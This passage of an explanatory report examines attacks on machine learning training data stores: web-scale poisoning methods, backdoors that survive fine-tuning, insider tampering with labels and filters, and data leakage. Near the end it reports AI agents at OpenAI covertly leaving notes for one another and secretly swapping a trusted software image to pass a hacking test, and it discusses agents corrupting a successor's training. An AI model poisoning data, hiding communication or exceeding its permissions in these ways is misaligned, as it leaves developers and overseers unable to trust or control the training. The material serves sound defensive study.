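# Integrity and confidentiality of machine learning training data stores

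## What is a training data store, and what can go wrong with it?

A training data store is the collection of files, labels, metadata and access rules that a developer uses to train machine learning models. In a training run, a program reads examples from the store and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts those examples well. The model learns its behaviour from the data rather than from written instructions, so anyone who can add to the store or change it may be able to change what the model does, and anyone who can read it can find out what the developer taught the model.

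Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of general text to teach the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions, to teach the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. People also rate the model's answers, and their ratings become training data too.

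Developers say little about their stores, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This is partly so that people can exercise their copyright and data protection rights (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens. Its sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, and people's use of products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists commercially licensed datasets, a web crawl, and chats from users who allow it.

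A smaller, hypothetical store with the same structure might hold 100 million documents: 20 million from a licensed archive of books and newspapers, 70 million from a web crawl, and 10 million conversations between users and the developer's chatbot. This mixture is realistic, and it matters for security because different people can write to each part. Publishers under contract supply the archive, anyone with a website can contribute to the crawl, and anyone with an account can contribute conversations.

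### The life of a document

A crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, might fetch a programmer's tutorial on how to check a password. The store keeps a raw copy of the page with its web address and the date. A cleaning program then strips out menus and advertisements. Filters then reject many of the cleaned documents.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so readers can see how many documents were removed at each step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawl that gathered 238 million academic PDF files. Text extraction, with checks for language and spam, left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, and removing documents with sensitive personal details left 148 million. A final set of rules, including one that removed any document that was more than 30% tables, left 108 million.

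The step that removed personal details shows how much judgement data cleaning requires. One language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive information, and another classified the document by type from its first 5,000 characters. The aim was to drop a bank statement but keep a conference paper, even if both named the same person and employer. This rule seems sensible, but both models would have missed private details on page 40 of a report that looked public.

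Our tutorial is kept and labeled. Olmo 3's pipeline sorts documents into 24 topics and gives web pages a quality score. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are left out of training, and the highest-scoring 5% appear seven times each. Anyone who can edit the score can therefore change how often the model trains on a page without changing the page's text.

Some pipelines keep the data they reject. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) presents a family of search models whose training data started as about 1.4 billion English pairs of queries and documents. The pipeline attached the filter results to each pair as metadata and applied them only at training time, when 665 million pairs passed. A later user can therefore choose a stricter or looser threshold without running everything again. But rejected documents also stay in the store, and changing a flag may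 be enough to bring one back into training.

Next the developer selects documents for a snapshot, a fixed, named version of the dataset that a training run can reread unchanged. A manifest lists every item in that version. For Olmo 3, the team reduced a pool of over 9 trillion tokens to a mix of about 6 trillion. They chose the mix's proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

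Finally the text goes into the model. In the training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes, a program joined the documents end to end with a marker between them, then cut the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. The order depended only on the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so the same data and seed would give the same stream. The team used datasets that others had already filtered and did no quality filtering of its own, so it also inherited whatever those filters had missed.

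### What else the store holds, and why it is central

Besides the documents, a training data store includes labels and scores, metadata (address, date, licence), manifests, filter code and access keys. The keys are the credentials with which people and programs open the store, and anyone who copies one gains its owner's access. The filter code is easy to overlook as a target. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden changes to AI systems, gives two reasons to protect it. An outsider who knows how the filters work can write text that passes them, and an insider who weakens a filter can let bad data in without editing any document.

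Teams keep all this in one place mostly for convenience. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 language models, reports that pre-training data had been scattered across hundreds of separate datasets, which made experiments inefficient. The Ling engineers instead built large shared tables as the "central hub for all raw, processed, and trainable data", including one for web data with trillions of records. They also put the processing code under version control so that they could trace any item back to its origin. *BatchWeave* (2026), a system for feeding data to large training runs, also relies on shared storage and versioned manifests.

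Many training runs then draw on the same material. Anthropic says publicly that it may use the same training material at more than one stage, and again for newer models. A bad change to a shared store can thus affect every later run that reads it, and a stolen key with broad permissions may expose nearly everything. Scattered datasets are not obviously safer, since a developer without a complete list of its data is unlikely to notice when some of it changes. Even with a central store, processing creates more copies that need protection. According to *BatchWeave*, this intermediate data can be ten to a thousand times the size of the raw dataset.

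### Integrity and confidentiality

Data has integrity if it has not changed without authority, and confidentiality if only authorised people and programs can learn what it contains. Some writers, such as Banerjee and Aarne, define the integrity of training data more broadly to include high quality and freedom from poisoning. The narrow sense is more useful here because a developer can check it mechanically, whereas no mechanical check exists for whether data is true or harmless.

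The basic tool for that check is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If one character of our tutorial changes, so does its hash, and a developer who kept the old hash will see that the two don't match. A Merkle tree, or tree of hashes, lets a single hash represent a whole dataset. A digital signature links data to the person or organisation that holds a secret key. The holder uses the key to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code was made with that secret key from exactly this data. The signature does not show whether the signer was honest or whether somebody had stolen the key.

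Poisoning means supplying training data designed to make a model misbehave. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs unless a user's files contain a certain phrase. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

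In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the developers of DeepSeek R1 trained the model on it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. The attack needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case rests heavily on the attacker's own word.

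Tampering is unauthorised change, deletion or relabelling of data already in the store. Suppose a contractor with an editing account in the invented store changes the labels on 300 reviewed conversations from "good answer" to "bad answer". In each conversation, the chatbot had refused to help with fraud. The text stays the same, so a hash computed over the text alone would still match. Fine-tuning that relies on those labels would push the model away from refusing.

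An insider who plants a backdoor by editing stored documents is both tampering with the data and poisoning it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy (NIST, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for both inserting and modifying samples. "Tampering" is still a useful separate term for changes made inside the store, because locks and hashes can prevent or detect many of those changes but do nothing about a page that was malicious when it arrived.

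Leakage is the disclosure of training data, either directly from the store or through the trained model's outputs. The cause can be as mundane as an unsecured folder. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed the websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. It sat in an open Google Drive folder until the news site Business Insider drew attention to it. The spreadsheet contained guidance for making training data rather than a mass of private records, but a list of trusted websites would be useful to anyone choosing where to plant poisoned text. The weak point was a supplier's folder, outside the developer's own store.

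### Unchanged, of known origin, harmless

People often confuse three questions: whether the data is unchanged, whether its origin is known, and whether it is harmless. Suppose whoever wrote our password tutorial deliberately put a flaw in the sample code. The crawler saves the page accurately, every later hash matches the one from the day of the crawl, and the metadata gives the right address and date. The document is unchanged and its origin is known, but it teaches the model to write insecure programs.

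The answers can also differ in other cases. A recipe copied from site to site for twenty years may be harmless and unchanged since the crawl, although nobody knows who wrote it. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake without permission violates the store's integrity but harms no one.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A matching hash shows only that data has not changed since somebody first computed the hash. To establish origin, a developer needs provenance, the record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, notes that such records usually sit in metadata, so they too need protecting from tampering. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) acknowledges that a provenance record cannot show that a document's content is true. Harmlessness is the hardest of the three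 to establish, because it depends on what the model learns from the document in combination with all the others. The developer has to examine the content or the trained model, and neither examination is conclusive.

### Three attacker positions

What an attacker can achieve depends largely on their access to the store. Outsiders who can only contribute data are in the weakest position. In January 2026, for example, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the code contained logic errors meant to damage models trained on it. It was unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could easily filter out the code.

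Outsiders usually cannot tell whether their text survived the filters or entered a snapshot, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". In the invented store, the web crawl is open to anyone who can publish a page. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a subtler attack through the conversations, in which an attacker coaxes bad answers out of the chatbot and gives them a thumbs-up, hoping the developer will train on the rating. The licensed archive is harder to reach because the attacker must first get something past a publisher.

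A person or program with write access can do far more. This could be an engineer, a labelling contractor, an automated cleaning program, or a thief using a key stolen from any of them. Depending on their permissions, they can alter chosen documents, delete everything on a subject, change quality scores or replace a filter. They may also be able to check that the change reached the snapshot. Fine-tuning data is an attractive target because most of it comes from private sources and there is much less of it. Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on it to succeed more often, since an insider can study the filters first, and they suspect that developers vet it less strictly than web data. These are judgements, not measurements. They also count AI agents among the possible attackers. Companies already use models to write code and plan to use them for AI research, which would give a model with its own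 aims a chance to interfere with its successor's training.

An attacker with read access alone cannot change the model, but can copy the licensed archive, search the conversations for names and secrets, and study the filter code if the account allows it. NIST points out that access to training data or source code may be crucial to stronger attacks even when the attacker can modify neither. For example, an attacker who can read the invented store could learn which kinds of web page pass the filters, then publish a poisoned page of that kind on the web without needing write access to the store.

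Even when access rules keep the public out of the store, anyone who can query the finished model may be able to learn some of the store's contents, though only indirectly and unreliably. They may be able to work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) or recover some of the text itself (extraction). NIST warns that a model's outputs may reveal training data even if that data stayed confidential throughout training. A developer who wants a mathematical limit on this risk has to change the training method, for example by using differential privacy, which bounds how much any one record can affect the model.

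## How does poisoned data get in from outside, and how little is enough?

Outsiders cannot get into the data store, so they have to leave poisoned text somewhere the developer will collect it. Most early research on poisoning assumed that this step had succeeded. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two cheap ways to get chosen material into large public datasets. People still cite their figures, although dataset maintainers have since fixed part of the problem.

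### Web addresses that change hands

Because of copyright, privacy or storage costs, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. LAION-400M, with about 400 million entries, works this way. The list stays the same after publication, but whoever controls an address can change the image there. Domain names also expire when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can then serve any image under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address.

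The team priced the expired domains in ten datasets and found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each one for $60 a year or less. The makers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile its list of images, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000.

An attack like this only matters if people still download the datasets. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged the traffic. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then swapped 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The model gave a targeted image the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. They also searched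 two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind, and found only a domain speculator serving adverts.

Six of the datasets, LAION-400M among them, now publish a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool can check those hashes and discard any image that has changed. The check discards a lot of data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came with no hashes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, presents the $60 attack on LAION-400M as a current possibility, but the attack now works only on people who skip the check, and the price is years old.

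The invented store is mostly safe from this trick because its crawler saves a copy of each page when it visits, and a later change of owner doesn't affect that copy. The risk would return if the developer bought a list of addresses from someone else and fetched the contents itself.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Training datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. In a frontrunning attack, someone makes a malicious edit to an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it. Volunteers usually undo such edits quickly, but the snapshot will still contain the edit even if they remove it from the live site minutes later.

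Carlini and colleagues estimated how often a malicious edit would end up in a Wikipedia snapshot, without editing anything themselves. Using 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, they found they could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot program would reach an article. An edit succeeds if it comes before the program copies the article and nobody undoes it in between, so they estimated the chance of both for each article and took the average. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, "absent any other defensive measures". For other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with smaller Wikipedias often more exposed because their snapshots are easier to predict. The researchers did not expect anyone to reach such rates in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses.

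*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, but the original figure was a percentage of documents. Articles vary enormously in length, so the two percentages could be quite different.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or delay each snapshot and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots, so frontrunning is less clearly fixed than split-view poisoning.

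### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern training set. For example, it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, which was used to train the Olmo 3 models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Propagandists already use automated accounts to spread messages there, and those messages might end up in training data.

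Their method multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that a planted comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the developer's filters. They searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for comment sections. They edited the saved pages rather than posting on real websites, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the edited pages through Olmo 3's extraction tool and filters.

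| Stage | Share that passed | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English-language checks | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

About one page in 750 therefore reached the end with its poison intact. The filters caused most of the losses, but not because they recognised anything malicious. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, with 7.2% passing all the filters against 5.5% of the poisoned ones. Advertisements, the other route that Graf and colleagues tried, failed completely because Common Crawl's saved copy of a page doesn't include the advert's text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and the team tested this too. Rewriting removed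 gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

These rates come from one set of filters and a simulation, and they apply to pages that a crawler has already chosen to visit, which an attacker cannot know in advance. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison flatters the attack. To reach 0.13%, someone would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it, and the figure is a share of pages crawled, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of documents kept. (They also describe Carlini and colleagues as having edited Wikipedia, which they took care not to do.)

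To test whether such comments would change a model, the team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on web text containing small amounts of poison that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in which rival came out ahead, and recorded how often it gave the favoured version the higher probability. The model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean text, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

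Most of the bias disappeared after fine-tuning on clean instructions. The same two poisoned models then scored 53.6% and 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean one. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. So this kind of poison can get into training data and influence a raw model, but on this evidence it would do little to a large chatbot's preferences.

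### Conversations and hired contributors

Users supply the 10 million conversations in the invented store directly, without a crawler. The simplest way to abuse this is to coax the chatbot into a bad answer and then rate it highly. A less obvious target is the safety classifier that guards the chatbot. Some developers collect new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), generate variations on them, and train the classifier to recognise them all. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that instructions hidden in a submitted jailbreak can add poisoned examples to the classifier's training data, for instance to make it block harmless requests.

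Developers also pay outside contractors to write and label examples. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, but that researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web. Graf and colleagues' survival rates are of little use here, because developers select conversations and contractors' work by quite different rules than they use for web pages. A small number of poisoned examples could be enough, however. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned instruction examples taught a model to treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

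### Has it happened?

The claim that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1 rests on *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny (2025). They report that a prompt mentioning Pliny's jailbreaks made the model drop its restrictions even though it had no web access. Figueroa concluded from this that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks.

That could well be true. But the post was written without access to the training data and includes no statement from DeepSeek. It also reports no test of the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the model had learned from the collection or from other pages about Pliny, or whether any similar prompt would have worked. The post's "Confirmation" section contains only a tweet by Figueroa. A year later, Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless wrote that Pliny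 had "successfully backdoored" the model.

A similar case shows how easily people can mistake another kind of attack for data poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny also got the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this poisoning too, but by Pliny's own account, the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had planted online months before. The text reached the model while it was answering, not through its training data.

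### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion poisoned tokens, which few outsiders could place. Souly and colleagues tested whether a share was the right measure.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. All the poisoned documents contained the same backdoor, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

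The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

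In the invented store, 250 documents would be one in every 400,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents picked at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Graf and colleagues combine this number with the survival rate for web comments. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. But 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and a comment of 37.5 words is only a small fraction of that.

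### Testing the result

Gibberish is a crude goal, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Starting from an earlier or later point made no real difference.

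A model adjusts its weights once for each batch of examples, and when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them overall. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor, but they have not tested this. An outsider's documents would probably be scattered across many batches anyway.

Fine-tuning followed much the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then fitted a formula to the results, in which S is the attack's success rate, n is the number of examples in the dataset and b is the number of poisoned ones:

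S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, and n has less and less influence on the result. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The paper cautions that other formulas might fit as well, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but extra clean data also barely helped in the raw results. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes tested. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the model's weights, had a much bigger effect. In a dataset of 1,000, the number needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

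It is an open question whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is nearly 40 times the size of the one used for the largest model in the experiment. The behaviour taught in the experiment was also very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as sending private data to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also ask whether harder behaviours need more poison.

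### Surviving the rest of training

A backdoor planted in pre-training must also survive fine-tuning, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. Souly and colleagues trained their German-speaking models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But this training targeted the same behaviour that the backdoor produced. Ordinary safety training similarly targets harmful answers, but it cannot target a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

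*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another backdoor that did not last. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 items in a fine-tuning set of 24,500, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text containing 0.1% poison. Each model then went through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which turned it into an agent that does tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, and it survived all three stages. They ran each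 agent on every test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. When the trigger was text that might occur naturally on the victim's computer, the success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion and 92.7% for the 4-billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%.

The 0.1% dose was large, at 100 million tokens, or nearly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier dose. However, all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow. It does show that clean fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove the effects of poisoning, and that the problem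 may get worse with model size.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. A developer who found the backdoor later might not be able to remove it completely without harming the model. That problem is still unsolved, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

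Larger models retained this backdoor better, whereas larger models in Graf and colleagues' study lost more of their bias towards Boeing. Both teams used 0.1% poison, so the proportion of poison alone does not explain the difference. The trigger might explain it, because plenty of ordinary text about aircraft counteracts a preference for Boeing, but little or no clean text would train a model to respond differently to the trigger. This is only a guess, since the two studies also differ in their documents, fine-tuning and measures of success.

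### When the share matters, and when clean data makes things worse

The near-constant number applies to backdoors with a trigger. General damage to a model's quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly fit a power law:

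Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a changed with model size and training length. Other things being equal, a fixed number of bad documents does less harm in a larger dataset, because ε is smaller. An attacker trying to make a model worse at everything would therefore need far more than a few hundred pages.

The exponent a was not a whole number, which surprised Halder and colleagues. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, so a small change to its parameters raises the error very little. If that change grows smoothly with the amount of poison, the damage should grow with the square of the amount, so halving the poison should cut the harm to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove this and then look for what could cause exceptions. They suggest that language contains many rare but informative examples, and that a model cannot learn fully from these without also becoming more sensitive to poison.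 They show that this happens in a simplified mathematical model, but it remains a hypothesis for real language models.

Some fine-tuning attacks also depend on the share of poisoned examples. One attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) aims to make a model mention Catholicism more often. It worked just as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a poor guide to whether this attack will succeed, though it is a good one for Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

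Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users and trained again. This time the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

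Their explanation is that the model needs contrasting examples. If every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German, and the model tends to link German to the task rather than the name. Ordinary lists without the name rule out the task, which leaves the name. The attack still needs a minimum amount of poison. In a related experiment, 600 poisoned examples had a strong effect once the team added clean ones, but 100 had almost no effect.

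Testing suspicious data on its own is therefore risky. Suppose the store's developer has doubts about a batch of 5,000 conversations and fine-tunes a spare model on just those. The model might behave normally, and the backdoor might appear only after the reassured developer mixes the batch with 100,000 harmless conversations for the real training run.

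## Who can alter data already in the store?

In Graf and colleagues' simulation, an outsider's poison survived text extraction and filtering on only about one crawled page in 750. Someone with write access can avoid those steps by editing a document that has already passed them.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume, from Souly and colleagues' experiments, that about 287,000 poisoned tokens would plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an outsider must supply 287 million tokens to get 287,000 through. Someone who can edit documents after filtering needs only 287,000. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the filter's assumed accuracy, so an attacker gains more from write access when a developer's filters are better.

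### More than adding documents

The contractor who relabels 300 refusals as bad answers adds no text to the store. An insider can also do damage by deleting text. Suppose an attacker wants the model to recommend an insecure way of storing passwords. The web crawl probably contains a few tutorials that use the method and thousands that warn against it. An outsider can only add more bad tutorials, but an insider can delete the warnings. A reviewer who read everything that was left would find only mistakes that real people had made. To detect the deletion, someone would have to compare the store with an earlier list of its contents.

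An insider could also alter metadata. If they changed a crawled page's recorded source to the licensed archive, any rule that treats the archive as trusted would then cover the page. Or they could raise quality scores. With the sevenfold repetition in the Olmo 3 example, 36 poisoned pages with top scores would appear 252 times. These repeats might not have the same effect as the 250 different documents that Souly and colleagues tested.

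An attacker needs to make even fewer changes to a small fine-tuning dataset, perhaps a few dozen by Souly and colleagues' estimate. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite no evidence of how any company checks it.

Even careful checking might not be enough. A simple backdoor's trigger appears in the examples as plain text, so a search could find it. But Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They also cite *Phantom Transfer*, an attack whose poisoned examples a language model failed to filter out even when told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

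### Changing the filter

Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to weaken a filter. An attacker can replace a working filter with a less accurate one, or interfere while the developer is still building the filter, for example by corrupting the filter's training data.

In the hypothetical store, reviewers might label 20,000 web pages as good or bad to train a quality filter. A reviewer who marked every page from certain websites as good could train the filter to accept pages from those sites in every later crawl. Nothing in the store would look altered, because the pages themselves would be unchanged.

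Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples and checking that the filter catches them. This would probably expose a crude replacement of the filter, but it would miss a filter that someone had weakened against one kind of text, unless the planted samples included that kind. They also recommend that several people approve any change to a filter, and that different teams work on different stages so that few insiders understand the whole pipeline. They admit that separating the teams would slow the work, might produce worse filters, and would concentrate power in the few people who still understood the whole pipeline.

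### Who has write access?

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, and expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They largely discount ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or theft.

Banerjee and Aarne present these rankings as judgements, and their evidence is indirect. They cite states that sabotaged industrial equipment, executives at Enron and Theranos who committed fraud, and experiments in which language models deceived their developers. None of these examples involved altering training data. Their claims about what poisoning can do are better supported, because researchers have planted backdoors with small amounts of poisoned data. The only real attack on a model that they cite is Pliny's, which came from outside and is in doubt,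 as explained in the previous section.

**Employees** may be able to alter stored data with their normal permissions, and they know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the data and the training systems directly and attract less attention.

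The closest thing to a public insider case is a lawsuit by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TechNode (2024) reported that the company was suing a former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024, out of frustration over how the company allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the allegation as deliberate sabotage of the team's training tasks. These are allegations, and they concern code rather than data. ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected.

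**Suppliers of labelled data** may never log in to the developer's store, but their files enter it by an approved route, so anyone who can edit those files before delivery has much the same power over them as an insider. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the data supplier Scale AI managed work for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents containing instructions, training data and other project material. Anyone with the link could open them and edit some of them. This made tampering possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the documents.

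Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets used after pre-training can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Banerjee and Aarne would like suppliers to provide a verifiable record of everyone who handled their data, but say methods for this need more research.

**AI agents** also need permissions to write code or process data inside an AI company. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably could not yet corrupt a successor's training, but might soon be able to. Events at OpenAI in 2026 make the first part of that view seem less certain. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that stored software packages. They could write there because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for installing software. Shared credentials also make it harder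 to tell afterwards which agent did what.

In July, agents taking a test of hacking ability went further and secretly replaced a trusted software image in the same service with their own. A program requesting the original could have received the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had used it. The image belonged to a test environment, and the agents were trying to pass the test, not to influence a later model. But an attacker could replace a trusted dataset in the same way.

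### Keys left in public

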